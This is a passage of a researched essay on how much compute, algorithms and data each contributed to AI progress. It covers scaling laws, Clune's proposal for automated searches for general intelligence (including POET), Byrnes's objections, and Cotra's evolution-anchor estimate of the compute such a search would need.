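Progress after 2012 is easier to measure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. Training it would have taken about three hours on the two cards used for AlexNet. With the methods of 2019 and the same photographs, researchers could therefore have reached that accuracy on much slower machines than those of 2012.

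Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a statistical model to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to gains in image recognition. They attributed 25 to 70 percent of the gains to algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to compute and 10 to 30 percent to data. These ranges are too wide to tell whether algorithms or compute contributed more.

Both studies compare neural networks with other neural networks. They can't measure the change that matters most to Sutton, from hand-coded vision to learned vision, because as far as anyone knows, no amount of compute would have made a hand-coded program as accurate as AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown say that the gain from making a new capability possible can be astronomically large, so they think 44x may greatly understate the progress in image recognition.

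### What scaling laws show

Scaling laws isolate the effect of compute better than history can, because researchers keep the method the same and change only the size of the run. Kaplan and colleagues' law has loss falling as compute to the power -0.05. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed version, often called the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

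loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data.

If the developer divides compute well between parameters and tokens, the part of the loss above 1.69 is proportional to compute to the power -0.154. It is 1.0 at 5.4 x 10^19 FLOP, 0.70 at ten times as much compute and 0.49 at a hundred times. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of what is left, so each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

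GPT-3 shows why it matters how compute is divided between model size and training data. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, its predicted loss is 2.00. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same predicted loss with a third of the compute, without needing a new kind of network. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and data about equally.

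Scaling laws are good evidence that compute improves prediction when the method stays the same. But a smooth scaling curve doesn't mean that the method is good, since older and worse architectures have smooth curves too. The constants depend on the architecture and the data, and a curve may not continue far beyond the runs used to fit it. Scaling laws also don't give the loss at which a model can write a working program or carry out a research project.

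### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of compute and better algorithms to progress in language models. They collected scores for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on at least one of three standard collections of text. To represent better algorithms, they modified the Chinchilla formula so that the effective numbers of parameters and tokens grow by a fixed percentage each year. Under this formula, a network from 2020 performs like a larger one from 2015 that trained on more data.

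They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. This adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Those gains are 4.3 orders of magnitude for algorithms and 6 for compute, so compute accounts for 58 percent of the total.

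They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the improvement between particular pairs of models among its causes. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one contributes. Larger models and datasets explain 59 percent of the improvement from a 2012 simple recurrent network to a 2016 long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before the transformer. They explain 93 percent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Overall, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the gains to scale and the rest to algorithms.

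The 22,000x figure is less certain than its wide use suggests. Ho and colleagues never directly observed a gain of even 10,000x. Developers adopted better algorithms and more compute at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The method also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. Epoch AI reports that Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for the rate is 1.5x to 64x a year.

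### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the improvements behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, and including the change from LSTM to transformer, they reduced it by 7.9x, although multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7x. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total was below 100x.

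So they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 x compute^-0.067
- transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 x compute^-0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage depends on the size of the run. Setting the two losses equal gives the saving at each scale:

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Saving |
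|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 x 10^15 | 7x |
| 10^18 | 3.9 x 10^16 | 26x |
| 10^20 | 1.1 x 10^18 | 94x |
| 10^22 | 3.0 x 10^19 | 340x |

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching to the transformer gave a 352x gain, better balance of parameters and data gave 3.7x, and everything else gave 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. The first two make up 88 percent of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and both grow with scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20x, less than the 32x expected from ten years of Moore's law.

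The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. The efficiency of a series of increasingly large transformers with mixture-of-experts layers seems to improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues assume these models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so there is no yearly improvement relative to that baseline.

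The study's weak point is its extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version projected its curves five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Small errors in the exponents grow over that distance. If the gap between the exponents changes by up to 25 percent in either direction, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the 3,360x total ranges from 485x to about 36,000x. But the study may also understate how much depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the mixture-of-experts advantage also grows with compute. One estimates the advantage at 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20x at 10^20 FLOP.

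### Why the two causes can't simply be added

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme model of algorithms that need scale:

capability = min(A, T) x T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Suppose both start at 1 and rise to 100:

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability |
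|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the algorithms improve first, they add nothing, and the growth in compute then seems to deliver the entire 10,000-fold gain. If compute grows first, it delivers 100x and the algorithms deliver another 100x. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute's share is 100 percent or 50 percent depending on which came first, even though the start and end points are the same. Averaging the two cases, as Shapley values do, gives 75 percent. That is a reasonable way to share the credit, but half of the gain in orders of magnitude required both causes.

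Compute may also have influenced which algorithms people invented. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute had stayed flat, they might have found better methods for small models. Some of the progress credited to algorithms would then be due to compute, and experiments that compare existing algorithms can't show how much.

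Scale also affects which ideas researchers recognise as good. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a method could do worse than its alternatives in small tests but better in large ones. An automated search that judged candidates by short training runs that use little compute could make both mistakes.

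### How much came from better data

Many studies of algorithmic progress attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute does not explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of this improvement comes from better data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea by training small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, each typical of a year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest held text from across the whole web that a trained classifier had selected as useful. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests instead of on loss, because losses on different datasets can't be compared.

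At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data helped as much as using 12x the compute, and the newer recipe helped as much as using 3.7x. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44x. The newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year, so the separate gains overlap here too.

Both numbers may change a lot at larger scale. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter most for small models, which have little room for useless text. Forethought cites a study that found filtering data harmful once there was enough compute. Patel and Han also think new model designs were valuable mainly because they let developers use more compute. Large runs can fail when the updates to the weights become huge or vanish, or when chips run out of memory. A design change that prevents these failures may make a much larger run possible even if it saves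 no compute in a small experiment.

Newer post-training methods are harder to assess because developers publish little about how much compute these methods use. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward it. Epoch AI's best guess for combined progress in algorithms and data, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x.

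### GPT-6 Astra and the claims about AGI

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit neatly into either kind of age. It came from OpenAI's largest training run, but the record for training compute had less than doubled since Grok 4, so compute alone probably explains little of the improvement since Grok 4. Epoch AI says AI abilities also improved without much growth in training compute in the year before its review, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

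People designed the methods behind Astra. However, according to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. This is still far from an automated search that starts with something simple.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Press accounts differed on the company's position. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI regarded Astra as the likely onset of AGI, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026)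 reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI.

Others rejected the description. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported the objections of Australian specialists. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on scale alone, called the model impressive and probably a real advance, but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Astra had scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99 percent with a different software set-up. Marcus did not accept these scores as proof of AGI.

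Marcus was more interested in how Astra got its score. It wrote down compact symbolic models of each environment that recorded where objects were and what each control did. Marcus felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But if Astra learned to make these models in training, without engineers building the ability in, it would be a good example of Sutton's lesson. OpenAI had published too little about Astra for Marcus to tell how it worked.

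## What an automated search for general intelligence would have to do

Even if GPT-6 Astra did learn to build symbolic models without help, people wrote its learning procedure. Clune proposes automating that work too, with a search he calls an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA.

Clune begins with how much people would have to design without an automated search. His "very partial" list of parts that general intelligence might need has nearly 60 entries, such as convolution, attention, memory and planning. Researchers would have to find the right version of each part, and a version that works well with some parts may fail with others. The successful combinations he cites joined about 6 to 13 parts. He grants that a few parts might be enough, and progress since 2019 gives that possibility some support, since leading language models rely mostly on the transformer, pre-training on text and reinforcement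 learning.

### The three parts of the proposal

An AI-GA would search over architectures, learning algorithms and training environments.

Architecture search tries different layers and ways of connecting them. Animal brains contain many specialised modules wired together in particular ways, and Clune finds it daunting to design anything so complicated by hand. Researchers had studied architecture search more than the other two parts, and by 2019 it had produced some of the best image-recognition networks.

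The search over learning algorithms is usually called meta-learning, or learning to learn. One family of methods keeps an ordinary learning rule and looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any of a range of tasks in a few steps. Another uses the outer loop to find the learning rule itself, by training a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next in the activity of its units. After the outer loop finishes, the weights stay fixed, but the network still improves at a new task with practice because its activity stores what it has learned.

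Clune and his colleagues also tried networks whose weights keep changing after the outer loop has finished. In some, a connection gets stronger when the units at both ends are active together. In others, certain units switch learning on or off elsewhere in the network, which can stop a new skill from overwriting an old one. One such system learned 600 tasks in a row.

The remaining part is generating environments automatically. This covers the tasks or worlds in which a system trains, the rewards that define success there, and the order of the tasks.

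People would still supply some of an AI-GA's starting pieces, which might include a type of artificial neuron and populations of agents in separate niches. Clune objects to calling the approach evolutionary, because the outer loop could replace random variation and selection with gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter to improve the result.

### Why environments are the hardest part

Clune calls generating environments the least studied and probably the hardest of the three. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that adopts his division, still describes research on it as "very sparse".

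Self-play isn't enough to produce general intelligence, because the rules of the game stay the same even as an improving opponent makes the task harder. A program that only plays Go won't learn to drive or write poetry, however long it trains.

One could instead define intelligence, measure it, and reward the generator for environments that raise the score. But people don't agree on a definition, and even a good measure would probably fail as a guide because the reward would be sparse, with most candidates getting no signal. Clune borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the test can't guide selection until something about as clever as a child exists.

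The reward would also be misleading, or "deceptive" in the field's jargon. The steps toward a very ambitious goal often look like no progress, while steps that raise the score lead to a dead end. For example, the microwave oven came out of work on radar, and paying engineers to heat food faster would probably have produced better stoves instead.

Clune therefore prefers an open-ended search, which keeps producing new problems and solutions without aiming at a final goal. In nature, gazelles create an opportunity for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes that live inside them. He expects general intelligence to appear eventually as the solution to some of these problems. This is the most speculative step in his proposal, because evolution also produced grasses, fungi and bacteria, which thrive without brains. A search could likewise keep producing problems for a very long time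 without any requiring general intelligence.

Some existing methods supply pieces of such a search. Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how well they do the task. It has solved problems on which searches that rewarded task performance got stuck. Quality-diversity algorithms keep the best candidate of each kind, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. If a variant of one robot is the best of another kind, it replaces the previous best of that kind.

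Nobody knows what to reward an environment generator for. Clune suggests favouring environments where agents trained elsewhere learn faster than untrained agents but still have something to learn. He doesn't expect this idea or his others to simply work.

### How POET generates environments

His group first attempted this part in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), which tested the POET algorithm on a simulated two-legged robot that crosses obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world. Eight numbers define each course by setting the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A small neural network with about 2,800 weights controls the robot's hips and knees.

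The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with one course, which is flat ground, and one controller with random weights.
2. It trains each controller on its own course. In each round it makes 512 slightly altered copies of the controller, tries them all, and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored well.
3. From time to time it copies courses and changes their numbers at random, for instance by widening the gaps. It copies only courses on which the controller scores at least 200, which usually means that the robot reaches the end.
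4. It tries the parent course's controller on each new course and throws the course out if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
5. It ranks the remaining courses by how much their numbers differ from those of the five most similar courses, past or present, and admits the most unusual ones.
6. When there are more than 20 active courses, it removes the oldest.
7. At regular intervals it tries each controller on all the other courses, both as it is and after one round of training there. A controller that beats the current one replaces it.

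One run shows why the transfers in the last step matter. On flat ground, the robot learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. After 400 rounds, POET created a course with small stumps and copied the controller there, where it kept tripping. Several hundred rounds later, that copy had learned to stand up and jump. In round 1,175, POET copied it back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching controller and later scored 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching controller reached only 309 and showed no sign of standing up.

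Wang and colleagues then trained new controllers directly on hard courses that POET had created and solved. On three of these courses, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well short of the 230 that counted as success. The robots had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Following the reward had led them away from a solution, in just the way Clune describes.

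A series of gradually harder courses, with as much training as POET had used, often worked for the easiest targets but not for the harder ones. This comparison somewhat favours POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. Nobody can choose a course in advance and rely on POET to solve it. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

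A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. With 20 active courses, 25,200 rounds of training need about 260 million trials, and testing the transfers adds about 180 million. Even if every trial lasted the full 2,000 time steps, the arithmetic in the controllers' networks would total only about 5 x 10^15 FLOP, a hundredth of AlexNet's training compute. If each core ran at 10^10 FLOP/s, the 256 cores could have done more than 400 times as much in ten days. Most of the time therefore probably went into simulating the robot and its world, or into running the software, and counting only the networks' arithmetic would leave out nearly all of the compute used.

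POET could only make harder versions of the obstacles that people had given it. It could not invent a door, a game of chess or a maths problem, and the robot's body never changed. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Clune would like a way of describing environments that can express any possible environment, which he calls "Darwin Complete", but he admits that this space might be too big to search.

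### Clune's argument from compute

Clune thinks an AI-GA is more likely than hand design to produce general intelligence first, though he is very unsure of this. He bases this partly on the bitter lesson, applied to the design of the learner. An AI-GA would need an extraordinary amount of computation by 2019 standards, but it could easily use more as soon as more became available. He also considers AI-GAs the only approach certain to work in principle, because evolution has already produced general intelligence this way.

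He concedes that hand design is more compute-efficient, and he expected it to produce the more useful systems in the near and middle term. He calls the amount of compute an AI-GA would need "an open question". If vastly more compute appeared overnight, he would be much more confident that the search would beat hand design.

Clune expects the search to need orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used, because he predicts that researchers will work out what environments contributed to evolution and reproduce it in a simpler form. A generator could also save computation by drawing tasks from textbooks and videos on the internet. But he doesn't estimate how many orders of magnitude this would save, and a projection depends on that number. For example, if the search needed ten orders of magnitude more computation than is available, saving three would still leave it impractical.

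A search can make use of any amount of compute only if there is always something new for it to find. POET's environments stop getting harder once their gaps and stumps reach their maximum size, and computers a thousand times faster would only reach that limit sooner.

Clune also warns that success could come suddenly. A search might produce nothing interesting until someone adds a missing ingredient, and then make rapid progress with the same amount of compute. If so, it would be hard to predict success from the trend in compute or the results of earlier searches.

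### What a search costs

The rough formula for a search's compute needs a separate term for testing:

search compute = candidates x (compute to train one + compute to test one) + compute to propose them

Suppose a search tries 10,000 new designs and trains each with as much compute as GPT-3:

10,000 x 3.15 x 10^23 = 3.15 x 10^27 FLOP

This is over three times the compute of GPT-6 Astra's training run, and it leaves out testing and proposals. Testing a language model takes little compute by comparison. If each candidate processed 10 million tokens of test questions, that would add about 3.5 x 10^18 FLOP, or a thousandth of one percent. But testing candidates in a simulated world could easily take most of the compute.

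With H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, the search would cost about $4.4 billion, not far below the $5 billion that OpenAI is thought to have spent on research and development compute in 2024. It would produce a model that used no more compute than one from 2020. The same search at GPT-6 Astra's scale would take 9.4 x 10^30 FLOP.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that the best known way to turn a fixed amount of compute into capability is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. In the example, a single run could use 10,000 times as much compute as each candidate. To match it, the winning design would have to be worth a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which is almost half of the disputed 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to about a decade of better algorithms.

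However, a good design can be reused in later training runs. If the search found a way to halve the compute needed for a given result, it would save about 4.7 x 10^26 FLOP on each run of GPT-6 Astra's size, and seven such runs would save at least as much compute as the search used. This assumes that the saving found at GPT-3's scale still holds with 3,000 times as much compute.

### Ways to make a search cheaper

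Most shortcuts either replace the full test of a candidate with one that uses less compute or reduce the number of candidates. The amounts below are made up to illustrate how much compute each shortcut could save in the search above.

| Shortcut | Example | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 full runs | 3 x 10^27 |
| Small proxies | 10,000 runs with a thousandth of the compute, then 10 full runs | 6 x 10^24 |
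| Early stopping | Stop every run at 1%, continue the best 1,000 to 10%, finish the best 100 | 9 x 10^25 |
| Shared weights | One shared network that takes as much compute as 10 full runs, then 10 full runs | 6 x 10^24 |
| Better proposals | 1,000 full runs instead of 10,000 | 3 x 10^26 |

Researchers who design models by hand also commonly test their ideas on small models first. According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, OpenAI used small models to tune GPT-4's training before the full run. But the ranking of designs can change with scale. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers cross at about 10^13 FLOP. If the curves hold at such small scales, a search that tested its candidates with less compute than that would have rejected the transformer, even though it is hundreds of times more efficient than the LSTM at large scale.

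A search that stops training runs early will tend to favour candidates that learn fast at first, even though some training settings give quick early gains and a worse final result. This could be a serious mistake in a search for general intelligence. A foal walks within hours of birth and a human child takes about a year, so a test of young animals would not have picked out the human.

With shared weights, the search trains one large network that contains all the candidate architectures as overlapping parts. Each candidate takes its weights from this network and needs no training of its own. But those weights are a compromise among thousands of designs, so the design that performs best with them may not perform best when trained separately. The method also can't compare learning rules, because the candidates don't use their own rules to learn the shared weights.

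Better proposals reduce the number of candidates a search has to test. Clune mentions surrogate models, which can predict how well a design will do without a full test. Such a model is most reliable for designs like those it was trained on, so it may steer the search away from new ones. A language model that suggests changes, like the agent in Karpathy's experiment, has a similar bias towards ideas that people have written about. Its training compute also arguably belongs in the search's total.

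A generator can also reduce the compute each run needs by producing better training data. Clune and his colleagues trained one network to make artificial images for teaching another to recognise handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster from these images than from real digits. That figure does not include the compute used to train the first network. The first network was also trained for a single known task, which an open-ended search would not have.

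### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone will build general intelligence through automated search, however much compute there is. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, much as engineers learned to build flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics rather than by breeding machines over many generations. People had invented every learning algorithm in common use when he wrote in 2021.

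Byrnes also has a theoretical reason for expecting this to continue, which is that automated design works best for things that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks, dogs and chairs look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and he thinks it works by fairly simple principles, such as the idea that things seen once will probably turn up again.

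The time each trial takes limits how much information a search can gain. Byrnes guesses that an early general intelligence would need at least weeks or months to build up its understanding of the world from nothing. Suppose a search ran 10,000 candidates side by side for a month, kept only the best, and repeated this for ten years. Picking one candidate out of 10,000 gives about 13 bits of information, so 120 rounds would give about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. The human genome, by comparison, holds up to a gigabyte. Running more candidates at once hardly helps, because ten times as many add only 3.3 bits a round.

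A search can get more information from each trial by using every score, as POET's training does, or by calculating gradients through the whole learning process. But Clune says that the computation and memory needed for these gradients limit how long each task can last, so they are hardest to use on long tasks, where Byrnes thinks the problem lies.

Byrnes adds that a learning algorithm found by search might run orders of magnitude more slowly than one people understood. To sort a list, for example, it might use a clumsy series of matrix multiplications, whereas a programmer would use an ordinary sorting routine.

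### Tuning and full search

Byrnes expects automated search to help choose settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. His objection applies only when the search does most of the design work and the programmers cannot explain how the result learns.

A reply under Byrnes's post asked whether search had already invented a learning algorithm. Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) had used an automated search to look for a loss function, the formula that a reinforcement-learning system tries to minimise. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a classic method in which a system corrects its predictions using its own later ones. Byrnes answered that the formula contained at most 104 bits of information and would go into a program with probably thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure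 that their search language could express known methods, so he was not surprised that the search found one.

The difference between tuning and full search is one of degree:

| Search | What people fixed | What the search chose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a learning rate from 16 values | Everything else | One number (4 bits) |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | The search language and the rest of the learning program | One formula (at most 104 bits) |
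| POET | The robot, the physics, the kinds of obstacle and the training method | Eight numbers for each course and about 2,800 weights for each controller |
| An AI-GA | A few basic materials, such as the type of neuron | The architecture, the learning rule and the environments |

The way POET generates environments is much closer to tuning than to a full search. Even a valuable success with tuning is therefore weak evidence that a full search would work.

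### The other replies

Some commenters thought the comparison with flying machines was unfair to machine learning, which already depends on automated search far more than aircraft design ever did. They said training is itself a search over billions of weights, and its results had improved enormously with little change to the outer algorithm. Byrnes agreed that such comparisons have limits, but pointed out that people had also improved the outer algorithms, for instance by inventing the transformer.

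Others argued that a search had already produced a learning algorithm in GPT-3, which can read a 1,000-word article and answer questions about it, although nobody programmed that ability. Byrnes added a caveat to his post but did not think this kind of learning would be enough, because GPT-3 could not keep building new knowledge on top of old without further changes to its weights. He also saw a problem in training a system both to store knowledge and to learn during a task, since the more it knows at the start, the less it gains by learning. This problem did not arise in evolution because the genome is far too small to hold what an adult knows, so the brain had to learn.

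Another commenter expected future systems to change their own weights as they work, using a rule found by training. The commenter also expected training to shape the network's large-scale structure, much as evolution shaped the brain. Byrnes guessed that the layout of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, might take only hundreds or a few thousand bits to specify, and that an automated search might well supply some of them. He would still call the result a human design. The two disagreed partly about what to call a human design and partly about how much of the design would be left to people.

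According to one reply, the slowdown from using a learned algorithm would be well under tenfold, since developers can choose a network whose basic operations suit the chip. Byrnes still expected a slowdown of orders of magnitude if the network had to use poorly suited parts to invent something like tree search, in which a program plays out many possible futures and compares them.

The same commenter agreed that meta-learning had made weak progress, and so raised their estimate of the compute a full search would need from roughly 10^28 operations to roughly 10^33 with foreseeable algorithms, but did not rule the search out. The lower figure is about ten times GPT-6 Astra's training compute, and the higher one is about a million times. The commenter did not show the calculation behind either estimate.

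## Estimating the compute a search would need from evolution

Nobody has yet run a search that produced general intelligence, so estimates of the compute needed usually start from evolution. Epoch AI describes evolution as a very large search algorithm that eventually found the human brain.

Cotra (2020) made the best-known estimate of how much computation evolution took, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate how much compute it would take to train TAI with 2020 methods, Cotra compared the problem with several biological processes, which she called anchors.

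### Cotra's calculation

The evolution anchor is the total computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons. It is the product of three numbers:

- **Time.** Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to the origin of animals, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10^16 seconds.
- **Animals alive at once.** Estimates for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, run from 10^20 to 10^22. Cotra uses 10^21.
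- **Computation per animal.** The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Cotra assumes 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm, or a little over one operation per synapse per second.

10^16 x 10^21 x 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

The calculation is based on worms, even though the goal is human intelligence, because worms make up most of the total computation over evolutionary history. Cotra found that animals with tiny nervous systems do about as much computation in total as those with the largest brains. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each do 7 x 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. For most of history there were far fewer people or none, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same.

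At 10^25 FLOP/s, evolution used as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's training run every 94 seconds.

### Which factor matters most

Changing one factor at a time shows how much the total depends on each:

| Factor | Cotra's value | Low and high values | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^16 seconds | 3 x 10^15 to 1.3 x 10^17 | 3 x 10^40 to 10^42 |
| Animals alive at once | 10^21 | 10^20 to 10^22 | 10^40 to 10^42 |
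| Computation per animal | 10^4 FLOP/s | 3 x 10^2 to 4 x 10^12 | 3 x 10^39 to 4 x 10^49 |

The low value for time counts only the last 100 million years, and the high value goes back four billion years, long before neurons existed. But this changes the total by only 1.6 orders of magnitude. Cotra's rounding matters even less, because using the closer figure of 2 x 10^16 seconds for 600 million years would only double the answer.

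Computation per animal matters far more, because nobody knows how much detail of a neuron a simulation has to include. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates the compute needed for several kinds of model. A very simple one takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Modelling the parts of each neuron separately adds three or four orders of magnitude, while treating groups of neurons as single units can reduce the total by two or three. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so the estimates range from about 300 to 4 x 10^12 FLOP/s per worm.

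Estimates for the human brain have the same problem. Ahuja and Schmidt note in their 2023 draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, that published figures range from 10^12 to 7 x 10^21 FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate eight years before Cotra, based on insects. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which they considered generous, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals. That makes 10^25 neurons. With the simple neuron model and a billion years of evolution:

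10^25 neurons x 10^3 FLOP/s x 3 x 10^16 seconds = 3 x 10^44 FLOP

This figure is about 3,000 times Cotra's because it is based on about 33 times as many neurons as the worms have, 30 times as much computation per neuron, and three times as many seconds.

Their published range of 10^31 to 10^44 is in FLOP/s, so it is easy to misread as total compute. It is the speed a computer would need to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. Multiplying by the 3 x 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of 3 x 10^38 to 3 x 10^51 FLOP. The lower end also appears to be a mistake, since their least computationally demanding neuron model gives 10^34 FLOP/s, or a total of 3 x 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is therefore slightly below the range their inputs imply.

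### Why Cotra treats it as a loose upper bound

Evolution is one of six anchors in Cotra's report, and it gives by far the highest figure:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network (three versions) | A model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, trained like today's networks | 10^32 to 10^37 |
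| Genome | A similar model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Cotra gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent and the three neural network anchors a combined 65 percent. She puts another 10 percent on the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. She can imagine someone defending 25 percent for that possibility, but not 50.

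For several reasons, she thinks 10^41 FLOP would probably be more than enough. Machine learning has made good progress on abilities that evolution strongly favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP, less than a second of evolution's computation. If evolution's efficiency were a good guide, AlphaStar would be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

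Cotra also thinks people could improve on natural selection quite easily. Instead of lowering the median from 10^41, she gave the distribution a spread of about five orders of magnitude and skewed it towards lower values. She left the median alone partly for simplicity, since she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She had also left out some things that might raise the total, such as the forerunners of neurons and the computation needed to simulate DNA, which in very simple animals might be more than the nervous system requires. She called leaving the median alone "an easy fudge" to make up for these omissions.

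Holden Karnofsky defends the whole method on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He finds it useful even though he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard.

The remaining 90 percent is Cotra's probability that some way of training a transformative model would work with no more compute than the evolution anchor. This includes training one enormous neural network that people designed, so her probability for a search from simple beginnings, like Clune's, could be much lower.

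### The cost of simulating the world

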